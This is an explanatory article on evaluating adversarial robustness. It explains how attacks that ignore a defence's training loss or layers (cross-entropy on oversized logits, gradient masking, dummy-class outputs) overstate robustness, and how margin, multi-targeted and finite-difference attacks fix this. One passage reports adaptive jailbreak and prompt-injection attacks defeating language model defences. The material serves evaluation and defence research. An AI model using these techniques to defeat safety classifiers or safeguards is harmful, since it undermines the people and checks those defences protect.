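# Overstated robustness of neural network defences: attacks that ignore the model's training loss and architecture

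## What a robustness number measures, and why a weak attack raises it

The adversarial robustness of a neural network is its ability to keep giving correct outputs on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Researchers study it in image classifiers, language models and learned security classifiers, which separate malicious items such as phishing pages or malware from harmless ones. A defence is a change to a model, its training or its surrounding system that is meant to make attacks on its inputs fail. Researchers test a defence by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails.

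A robustness number depends on the attack as much as on the defence. A defence looks equally strong whether no harmful inputs exist or the attack fails to find them. Published robustness figures have often been too high because the attack missed inputs that a better attack later found. A common cause is an attack that does not account for the defended model's training loss or layers.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

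A classifier assigns each input x to one of several classes. A neural network does so by computing a score for every class, and these scores are the logits. Write z(i) for the logit of class i. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p(i) = exp z(i) / Σⱼ exp z(j), and training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class y has a high probability:

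CE(x, y) = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp z(j)

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The probability of cat is then 87% and the loss is 0.14. If someone alters the photograph so that the logits become 2.5, 3 and 0, the network classifies it as a dog and the loss rises to 1.00. An adversarial example is a misclassified input that is close to a natural one. The altered photograph is an adversarial example if the change is small enough that the picture still plainly shows a cat.

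### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

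The perturbation budget, usually written ε, limits what the attacker may change. For images it is most often a maximum change per pixel. With ε = 8/255, no pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 8. Researchers assume that such small changes leave the true class the same, so any change in the model's answer is an error. Other fields need other limits. An attacker may rewrite large parts of a malware file as long as the program still does its damage, and for a language model the budget may be a number of added tokens, the units of text that the model reads.

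Research on these defences usually assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the defended model's architecture, weights and surrounding code. This follows a rule of cryptography that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883: a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a key that its owner can easily replace. Carlini and colleagues accept random numbers drawn afresh for each input as such a secret, but not a hidden algorithm. The threat model also should not limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

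### One step of the standard attack

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The standard way to do this is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and training. For a limit on the change per pixel, one step is:

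xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the altered input after t steps and y is the correct label. L is the attack objective, which the attacker tries to raise, and is the cross-entropy loss by default. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which L rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection, Proj, then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. If a pixel started at 100 and the budget is 8, a step that carried it to 110 would end at 108.

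The search starts at the original input or at a random point near it, and runs for ten to several thousand steps. A single step of size ε from the original input is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

There was good reason to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues took several images of handwritten digits (from MNIST) and everyday objects (from CIFAR-10), and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The final losses for each image lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions. But the networks in those experiments had ordinary layers, and PGD maximised cross-entropy, the loss on which such networks normally train. The result doesn't establish that PGD is reliable against a network with a different training loss or a layer that spoils the gradient, and many later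 defences had one or the other.

### Why every measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Let S(x) be the set of all inputs that the threat model allows in place of x, and let A(x) be the one that attack A returns. For a classifier f there are then two quantities:

robust accuracy under A = share of inputs for which f(A(x)) = y

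true robust accuracy = share of inputs for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

If the classifier is right on every member of S(x), it is right on A(x), because A(x) is one of them. But it may be right on A(x) and wrong on another member of S(x) that the attack never reached. Robust accuracy under A is therefore always at least as high as true robust accuracy. The excess comes from inputs on which the attack failed although S(x) contains a member that the classifier gets wrong, and these inputs are counted as robust.

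Ordinary test accuracy can be too high or too low, and a larger test set shrinks the error. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress that the error in a robustness test always makes the model look more robust than it is, and that more test data can't remove this error. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. Nobody can compute the gap exactly, because that would require searching all of S(x), but any better attack gives a lower limit on the gap.

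One attack estimated slopes by evaluating the model at pairs of nearby points, so it needed no gradients from the defence. It reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classification, to less than 10%, compared with 75% under the attack PixelDefend's designers had used. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it cut the accuracy of a denoising network from 75% to 0%, and that of a defence based on random resizing of the image from 36% to below 1%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from examples that PGD alters during training, started at 47% accuracy and lost almost none of it.

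*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect on a single model. The defence combined several networks and trained them to differ from one another. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1), using attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three random starts per image. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image far away and moves along the class boundary towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times lowered it to 0%. The networks' weights stayed the same throughout, so all 48 points had come from the weakness of the original attacks, and 38 of them disappeared with larger and more numerous steps.

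Only a mathematical proof can bound robustness from below, and such proofs exist for few networks, so for most defences the only known lower bound is zero. Where a proof does exist, its lower bound can be close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a digit classifier that had been trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its verified robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and the best combination of attacks left it at 93.96%, so the true value lies between those two figures.

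### Several attacks on the same inputs

An evaluator normally runs more than one attack and must combine the results into a single figure. For example, suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs before any attack. Attack A makes it misclassify 300 of those 900, and attack B makes it misclassify 500. Because some inputs are misclassified under both attacks, the two together succeed on 550.

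| Inputs | Number | Correct under A | Correct under B | Correct under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already misclassified | 100 | no | no | no |
| Defeated by A only | 50 | no | yes | no |
| Defeated by B only | 250 | yes | no | no |
| Defeated by A and by B | 250 | no | no | no |
| Defeated by neither | 350 | yes | yes | yes |
| Robust accuracy | | 60% | 40% | 35% |

The figure to report is 35%, though the true robustness may be lower because a third attack might defeat some of the remaining 350 inputs. An attacker with a copy of the model can try A and B on the same input and submit whichever version works, so an input is safe only if it survives both. Averaging 60% and 40% gives 50%, which doesn't correspond to any attacker. Averaging also rewards bad testing, because adding a useless third attack would raise the reported robustness to 63%, while the per-input count would still give 35%.

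Athalye and colleagues recommend the per-input rule, and it can make a large difference, as Croce and Hein's tests of four attacks on each of dozens of published models show. For one CIFAR-10 model with a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, the individual attacks gave 69.6%, 66.8%, 29.7% and 29.1%. Counting an input as robust only if it withstood all four gave 26.9%, while averaging the four results would have given about 49%. On another model, one attack left accuracy at its unattacked level of 79.3%, while the combined figure was 18.5%. For most of the models, the combination improved on the best single attack by only a fraction of a point. Per-input counting is therefore no substitute for a strong attack, and its main value is that adding a weak attack cannot raise the measured robust accuracy.

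### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the designers change the defence after the test, the old attack is no longer adaptive, and they need a new one.

No fixed collection of attacks, however good, can establish that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Designers can do this unintentionally by adjusting their model until the standard attack fails. A claim of robustness also covers every attack that anyone might devise, so one successful attack is enough to refute it.

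Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were robust, they picked thirteen that illustrated different ideas, all from three leading machine-learning conferences. For each, they read the paper and source code, wrote down hypotheses about why the original test might have missed something, and built an attack based on them. They circumvented all thirteen, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

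This is strong evidence, but the thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the result is not a failure rate for the field, although the team did report every defence on its initial list. The team also counted a defence as circumvented if its accuracy fell well below the published figure, even if it stayed above zero. One system, built from adversarially trained detectors, fell from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another, and the team doubted that anyone could push it much lower. Most of the others gave no more protection than an undefended or plainly trained baseline.

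The successful attacks used only well-known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had taken an "adaptive" attack that broke an earlier defence and run it on their own without adapting it to the new model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve language model defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text that a model processes). The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) was above 90% for most of the twelve. The original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority, typically after testing against a fixed list of known malicious prompts or a generic attack that was not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues judge this practice worse than the testing of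 image classifiers a decade earlier.

### Three faults in an attack

Attacks that overstate robustness tend to go wrong in one of three places, and Tramèr and colleagues describe a clear example of each.

An attack may maximise a quantity that has little to do with fooling the particular model. One defence trained a network to place the features of each image near a fixed point for its class, and classified new images by the nearest point. Its designers measured 24% accuracy under an attack that used cross-entropy, which the training had not used. An attack that directly targeted the distances to those points reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

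Even with the right objective, PGD fails if the gradient is zero, random or valid only over a tiny distance, a condition known as gradient masking. One defence used layers whose output jumps when the input changes slightly. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for the version that also had adversarial training. An attack that averaged the gradient over many nearby points found a usable direction and reduced that version's accuracy to 0.16%.

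An attack may also cover only part of the system. One defence compressed each image and rebuilt it before classification. Its designers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then showed that compression stopped them from working. An attack on the compression step and the classifier together succeeded after changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

Each fault can occur without the others, and repairing one does not repair the rest. An exact gradient of the wrong objective still moves the attack in the wrong direction, and an objective that suits the classifier does not account for a step that comes before it. All three repairs require the attacker to start from how the defended model trains and computes. A structure-aware attack is an adaptive attack that takes its objective and gradients from the defended model's own training loss and layers.

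### The order of work

An evaluator starts by fixing the threat model and measuring accuracy with no attack. The evaluator then reads the code to find out what the system computes when it makes a decision, which may be much simpler than the theory behind it, and bases the attack objective on that computation. The evaluator waits until the objective is set before checking whether gradients reach the input and replacing or estimating any that do not. If the defence has several parts, the attack must find a single input that gets past all of them.

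Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient steps on a suitable objective and adding complications only when those fail, because the failure of a simple attack is easier to explain. Each explanation suggests a change to the objective or the search, which the evaluator makes before running the attack again.

When the attack stops improving, the evaluator checks whether it is too weak by doubling the number of steps, enlarging the perturbation budget until any model should fail, and trying a search that uses no gradients. If these checks reveal no problem, the evaluator counts the inputs that survived every attack and reports their share as an upper bound on robustness, along with the threat model and each attack's settings.

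## Choose an attack objective that fits the training loss

PGD's default objective, cross-entropy, suits networks trained on cross-entropy because their logits usually lie in a range where the loss responds to small changes in the input. A network trained with another loss may have much larger or smaller logits, or its prediction may not come from comparing ordinary logits. PGD with cross-entropy will still run on such a network without an error, but its failure to find adversarial examples may be very weak evidence that the network is robust.

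The gradient shows one way this can happen. As the logits change, cross-entropy changes at these rates:

∂CE/∂z(i) = p(i) for each wrong class i

∂CE/∂z(y) = p(y) − 1 for the correct class y

For the earlier cat photograph, with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, the rates are −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02, so the attack lowers the cat logit and raises mainly the dog logit. All the rates shrink towards zero as p(y) approaches 1. An attack on an extremely confident network therefore has almost no gradient to follow, even if a small change to the image would fool the network.

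### Write down the rule used at inference

Before choosing an objective, the evaluator should write down the rule the finished model uses to turn an input into an answer. An attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds once the logit of any wrong class exceeds z(y), the logit of the correct class, so a natural objective is to maximise the wrong logit minus z(y). Other rules need other objectives. For example, a detector may reject an input whose score passes a threshold, and some attacks on language models target attention weights instead of output scores.

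Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the defence described earlier that assigns each image to the nearest of several fixed points. They argue that cross-entropy lets the features of each class (the vectors a network computes before its final answer) spread thinly over a large space. Packing them densely should help, they reason, because each training image then has more neighbours of its own class to learn from. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss does this directly:

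L(x, y) = ½ ‖g(x) − μ(y)‖²

Here g(x) is the feature vector of input x, and μ(y) is the fixed point, or centre, for class y. The designers place the centres before training, all at distance 10 from the origin and as far apart as possible, and training never moves them. Tramèr and colleagues write the finished network's rule without any of this theory:

f(x) = the class i for which ‖g(x) − μ(i)‖ is smallest

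### Logits of 0 and −200

On CIFAR-10, the defended network classified 92.7% of images correctly with no attack and 24.8% after fifty steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A network of the same design trained on cross-entropy classified only 3.6% correctly under PGD. The defence appeared to add about 21 percentage points of accuracy under PGD without the extra computation of adversarial training.

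Standard attacks expect logits, so the defence uses the negative squared distance to each centre as the logit of that class. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centres is about 222. If training has worked well and an image's features lie almost exactly on the correct centre, the correct logit is close to 0 and the other nine are near −222. Tramèr and colleagues found values of about 0 and −200. (The formula they print leaves out the square, but unsquared distances would give only about −15.)

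Softmax takes the exponential of these numbers. The exponential of 0 is 1, and that of −200 is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 10⁻⁸⁷ as zero. The probability of the correct class is then exactly 1 and the others are exactly 0, which makes the cross-entropy gradient zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it leaves the image unchanged.

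This happens whenever the correct logit exceeds the next largest by more than about 104. Images whose features lie far from their centre have smaller gaps and still give a gradient, which is presumably why a cross-entropy attack succeeds on some images.

Tramèr and colleagues first divided the logits by a large positive constant. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the classifier's answers stay the same, but the exponentials no longer vanish. Accuracy fell from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and based the objective on the network's decision rule. For each wrong class t, the attack minimised the squared distance ‖g(x) − μ(t)‖², and it succeeded if any of these searches changed the network's answer. This attack left accuracy below 0.5%, lower than the 3.6% the designers had measured for the undefended network.

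Rescaling removed the numerical fault but kept an objective that aims badly. If the logits are negative squared distances divided by a constant T, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the features is

(2/T) · ( Σᵢ p(i) μ(i) − μ(y) )

This vector points from the correct centre towards an average of all the centres, weighted by their probabilities. When the features start on the correct centre, the nine wrong centres are equally far away and have equal weight. The attack then moves towards the middle of the space and must travel a distance of 10 before any other class is equally close. A straight line to a single wrong centre reaches the boundary after about 7.5. The weights shift towards one wrong class as the features get closer to it, but a large T slows this shift, and a small T makes the exponentials vanish again. This calculation ignores how easily changes to the pixels can move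 the features in each direction. Some centres may be much easier to reach than others, which is another reason to try them all.

### The same fault in defensive distillation

The large gaps reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation, an earlier defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The designer trains one network on ordinary labels, then trains a second on the probabilities that the first produces. Both networks use a softmax that first divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature. After training, the designer sets T back to 1 in the second network and uses that network.

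On one network, defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5%, and Papernot and colleagues reported that it had reduced the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

Carlini and Wagner explained the effect the same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). Training divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. On a digit classifier, they measured an average sum of the logits' absolute values of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with T = 100. When T returns to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down, so the gradient of the softmax output vanishes.

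The original attack, which chose pixels by the gradient of the logits, failed for a different reason. It gave every logit the same importance, although changing one from −100 to −90 has no effect on the answer. The distilled network's larger logits made this weakness much worse. Carlini and Wagner switched to the gradient of the softmax output, divided the logits by T again inside the attack, and simplified how it ranked pixels. Success on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 36 pixels changed on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of attempts against an ordinary network, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they had tuned the attack for the distilled one.

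Rescaling was enough here because a distilled network still picks the class with the largest ordinary logit, and the temperature had changed little except the logits' size. The Max-Mahalanobis network also had oversized logits, but correcting their size didn't give the attack a good direction through the network's feature space. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

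### The margin loss

An objective can also avoid softmax altogether. The margin loss is the gap between the strongest wrong logit and the correct one:

M(x, y) = max over i ≠ y of z(i) − z(y)

The margin loss is positive exactly when an ordinary classifier gets the input wrong. In the cat example it starts at 2 − 4 = −2, and the attack has to bring it above zero. Its derivative is +1 with respect to the strongest wrong logit and −1 with respect to the correct one, whatever the size of the logits, so PGD with the margin loss takes the same steps even if a defence multiplies every logit by 100.

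The loss comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which compared seven objectives on 1,000 images of digits. The attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. With a randomly chosen target and a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid, the logit margin succeeded every time. The same formula applied to probabilities instead of logits succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its changes were about 25% larger.

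Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to softmax distorting the gradient. As an original image is changed into an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then climbs steeply. The average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. Their attack adds the objective to the size of the change, using a fixed weight to balance the two, and no single weight works well at both ends of the path. PGD with sign steps ignores the size of the gradient, so this affects it less until the numbers become too small to store. With the logit margin as the objective, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

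The choice matters less on ordinary networks. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that cross-entropy and the margin loss performed about equally well on most models, and they start with the margin loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable single choice on average, but cross-entropy beat it on some models. Switching between the two within one run lowered measured robust accuracy by about one further percentage point on average. Tramèr and colleagues also used the margin loss against an ensemble built on error-correcting codes, where the main problem was numerical.

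For the Max-Mahalanobis network, the margin between negative squared distances has a gradient that points straight from the correct centre to the nearest wrong one, so using it as the attack loss should avoid both faults of cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to the reader to test whether PGD with this loss could push accuracy towards zero.

### Attacking each wrong class in turn

The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is strongest at the moment, which may be one that can never win. Suppose a classifier has three classes and a single input value x, which the attacker may set anywhere between −1 and 1. The correct class is 0, and the other two trail it by these amounts:

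z(1) − z(0) = 0.7x − 1

z(2) − z(0) = −1.5x − 1

At x = 1, class 1 is still behind by 0.3. At x = −1, class 2 is ahead by 0.5, so an adversarial example exists. But class 1 scores higher than class 2 for every positive x, so increasing the margin loss from there moves x to the right until the attack gets stuck at 1. A random start has an even chance of landing on the positive side, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time.

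Gowal and colleagues use such a case to motivate their multi-targeted attack, which runs PGD once for each wrong class t, maximising z(t) − z(y), and keeps any input the model misclassifies. In the example, the run for class 2 moves left from any starting point and always succeeds. They also sampled a million random linear classifiers with three classes. The ordinary attack with two random starts found 96.2% of the adversarial examples, and 92.4% where only one wrong class was within reach. The multi-targeted attack found them all. They prove that it always finds the best attack on a linear model if the permitted inputs form a convex set and each wrong class gets at least one run.

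Deep networks have no such guarantee, and Gowal and colleagues construct examples of each method beating the other. In practice, the multi-targeted attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry's public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, the lowest figure on its leaderboard at the time. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry's digit classifier to 88.36%, but ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings reduced it slightly further, to 88.21%.

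The margin loss is better for a first attack, since one run takes about the same compute whether the model has ten classes or a thousand. Multi-targeted attacks are worth the extra compute for the final measurement, especially on a good classifier, where an attack can reach few wrong classes and a general search is more likely to move towards one it can't reach. They also help when success is easier to define for one class at a time, as with the Max-Mahalanobis centres. With many classes, the evaluator can limit the search to those with the highest logits, but may miss an easier target with a lower logit.

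### Hard to optimise, or not consistent

An attack objective can fail because the search cannot raise it, or because raising it doesn't produce errors. Tramèr and colleagues separate these cases by asking whether the attack would succeed if the optimiser always found the objective's best possible value. If it would, the objective is only hard to optimise, and rescaling, more steps or a different search may help. If the attack could still fail, the objective is not consistent, meaning that a better value doesn't always make the attack stronger.

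The evaluation of the Max-Mahalanobis defence may have had this deeper problem too, but the details are disputed. Tramèr and colleagues write that the designers, Pang and colleagues, used cross-entropy and made no adaptive analysis. Pang and colleagues write that they did adapt their attacks, and that their untargeted PGD maximised the training loss, which pushes the features away from the correct centre. According to the instructions published with their code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, the attack software uses cross-entropy unless the user edits one of its functions by hand. This may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show which version of the attack produced the published figures.

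The training loss would also have been a poor objective, because it increases with distance from the correct centre in any direction. Suppose the attack moves the features from the correct centre μ(y) to 2μ(y), directly away from the origin. The loss rises from 0 to 50, but the squared distance is now 100 to the correct centre and about 544 to each wrong centre. The gap between these squared distances has doubled from 222 to 444, so even a perfect optimiser could raise the loss while making the classification more secure.

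In an appendix, Pang and colleagues describe this objective as the best one for reducing confidence in the correct label, but recommend the difference between two distances for causing a wrong answer. They used that difference only in a separate attack, which looks for the smallest successful change. The average change needed was 0.17 for the defended network (Euclidean length, with pixel values from 0 to 1), 0.07 for the ordinary network and at least 0.63 for adversarially trained ones. By this measure, the defended network's robustness was much closer to the ordinary network's than it appeared from the PGD results.

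The designers had also run PGD for 100 and 200 steps without a further drop in accuracy, and had tried a gradient-free search, which left accuracy at 37% at its strongest setting. They took these results as evidence against gradient masking. But by their account the gradient-free search used the same objective as PGD, so it could not be used to test whether that objective was the wrong one.

### Why raising an upper bound need not cause errors

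Cross-entropy has a milder form of this problem even on the networks it trains. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, explains it by comparing what training and attack do with the loss. Let E be 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. E jumps between two values and has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a smooth loss ℓ that is never smaller:

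E ≤ ℓ

Cross-entropy meets this condition once it is divided by log 2. Training lowers ℓ, and since E can't exceed ℓ, E must be zero once ℓ is low enough. An attack raises ℓ, but this doesn't guarantee an error, because ℓ can become very large while E stays at 0. Robey concludes that a defender should minimise an upper bound on the error, while an attacker should maximise either the error itself or a lower bound on it.

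One of Robey's examples shows the failure with ten classes, of which the first is correct. Suppose the attacker can reach two inputs with these probabilities:

| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Margin (in logits) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.10 | right |
| Input B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | +0.04 | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects A, where the probability is spread over many classes but the correct class is still the most likely. Maximising the margin instead selects B, which is the adversarial example.

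More classes leave more room for such mistakes. With K classes, the correct class can lead with a probability as low as 1/K, so a correctly classified input can have a cross-entropy as high as log K. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or 0.69. Between those two values, cross-entropy doesn't determine whether the answer is right. This range is empty with two classes, but extends to 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand.

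Robey proves that if the maximum of z(j) − z(y) over all wrong classes j and all permitted inputs is positive, the input that attains it is an adversarial example. Otherwise, no adversarial example exists, apart from ties. The maximum can therefore be sought with one smooth search per wrong class, which is essentially the multi-targeted attack. But the proof applies to the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find.

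In Robey's experiments on conventional models, three networks trained with different forms of adversarial training kept 45.9%, 47.8% and 48.4% accuracy under forty steps of standard PGD. Ten steps of the margin search for each class left 43.6%, 44.3% and 44.8%, so the standard attack had overstated robustness by two to four points. On nine published CIFAR-10 models, thirty steps of the margin search came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks. The close agreement isn't surprising, because AutoAttack includes a targeted search of the same kind. An inconsistent objective therefore overstates robustness by a few points for networks with an ordinary decision rule, but the error can be far larger when the rule is unusual.

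### Dummy classes

Some recent defences change the rule by adding outputs. For a problem with K classes, the network has 2K logits, and each real class y is paired with a dummy class, y + K. Training steers normal images to the real class and adversarial examples to its dummy class. If the largest logit belongs to a dummy class, the system returns the corresponding real class.

This makes the usual margin loss inconsistent. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat produces logits of 1 for cat, 3 for dummy cat and 2 for dog, with all others lower. The ordinary margin is 3 − 1 = 2, which counts as a success, but the system maps dummy cat back to cat and gives the right answer. An attack succeeds only if some other class beats both members of the pair:

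max over i other than y and y + K of z(i) > max( z(y), z(y + K) )

In the example, the dog logit would have to rise above 3. An attack that lowers only the cat logit tends to push the image into the dummy class, where the model was trained to put such images.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an objective that lowers both logits of the pair:

L = α · CE(ẑ, y) + (1 − α) · CE(ẑ, y + K)

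α = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · ( z(y) − z(y + K) ) ) )

The weight α is close to 1 when the real class is stronger and close to 0 when the dummy is, so the attack concentrates on whichever is currently stronger. The constant c sets how sharply the weight switches, and a gradual switch worked better than an abrupt one. The vector ẑ contains the logits divided by the gap between the two largest logits, which keeps softmax in a range where its gradient is usable. A multi-targeted version instead raises a chosen wrong class and its dummy partner.

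The tests covered three defended networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255. Each network added dummy classes to some form of adversarial training. The first four attack columns below show single attacks, which used 100 steps, except for AutoAttack, which used 4,900. The last column used 1,000 steps. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training method with dummy classes | No attack | PGD | Margin loss | AutoAttack | DAWA | Multi-targeted DAWA |
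|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 88.8 | 62.7 | 73.0 | 58.6 | 32.0 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.7 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 40.7 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 89.5 | 63.8 | 74.9 | 57.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 70.7 | 29.6 | 48.6 | 25.2 | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.7 | 34.3 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 20.9 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 72.3 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 25.7 | 19.2 | 14.2 |

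AutoAttack overstated robustness by 10 to 29 points, although it ran for almost five times as many steps as the longest version of the new attack. On the first network, the new objective beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps. The margin loss, which is useful against oversized logits, did worse than cross-entropy on five of the six networks. It raises the score of the highest-scoring class other than the correct one, which here is often the harmless dummy class.

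Yu and colleagues derive the correct success condition but don't maximise it directly. Raising the cross-entropy of the real class can still strengthen its dummy partner, and only the changing weight corrects for this. Their objective is therefore not strictly consistent, and a margin built from the condition itself might find more errors. Even so, the two CIFAR-10 networks that had looked strongest fell from nearly 60% accuracy under AutoAttack to about 30% under their attack. Robey's conventionally trained network of the same architecture (ResNet-18) kept about 44% under the margin search. The training runs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the dummy classes, which raised accuracy on unaltered images, considerably reduced robustness.

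## Get usable gradients through unusual layers

PGD can raise an objective only if the gradient at the input points towards changes that increase it. A network computes its output layer by layer (the forward pass). Software then computes the gradient by multiplying the layers' derivatives, working from the output back to the input (the backward pass). A single layer whose derivative is zero, wrong or random can therefore spoil the gradient of the whole network and cause gradient masking, even if the objective fits the decision rule well.

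Athalye and colleagues found gradient masking in seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented six of them completely and one partially. Some of these defences had "shattered" gradients, which are missing or incorrect because a layer jumps between values or the computation is numerically unstable. Others drew random numbers for each input, so the gradient changed from run to run. In very deep computations, such as a network that repeatedly processes its own output, the gradient can also shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

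Numerical masking can occur in networks that have no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to recognise whether a voter had filled in a ballot bubble. For one image, a small convolutional network produced logits of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computation rounded to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanished as it had for the Max-Mahalanobis network. When the team trained this type of network only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at PGD's first step.

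The team then ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. When the attack could set every pixel to any value, accuracy stayed at 100% with cross-entropy but fell to 0% with the margin loss. At budgets up to 8/255, accuracy was 100% with either loss, so the masking made a difference only at larger budgets. A network also trained on ambiguous marks was far weaker. With cross-entropy, its accuracy was 17% at 4/255 and 65% at 16/255, but with the margin loss it was 0% at both.

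### A layer that rounds

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the network processes it:

q(x) = 10 · round(x / 10)

Rounding to the nearest 10 changes a pixel value of 52 to 50, as it does every value between 45 and 55. The derivative is therefore zero at 52 and everywhere else except at the jumps (45, 55, 65 and so on), where it doesn't exist. The layer gives PGD no direction to follow, although raising the pixel from 52 to 56 would raise the output from 50 to 60.

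A finite difference estimates the slope from two actual outputs instead:

slope ≈ ( q(x + h) − q(x − h) ) / 2h

At x = 52, the estimate depends on the step h:

| Step h | q(52 + h) | q(52 − h) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 60 | 40 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 1.00 |

A step of 10, the distance between levels, gives a slope of exactly 1 from any starting point, as if the layer did no rounding. A tiny step gives a slope of zero almost everywhere and a huge slope at a jump. At x = 55, for example, a step of 0.001 gives a slope of 5,000.

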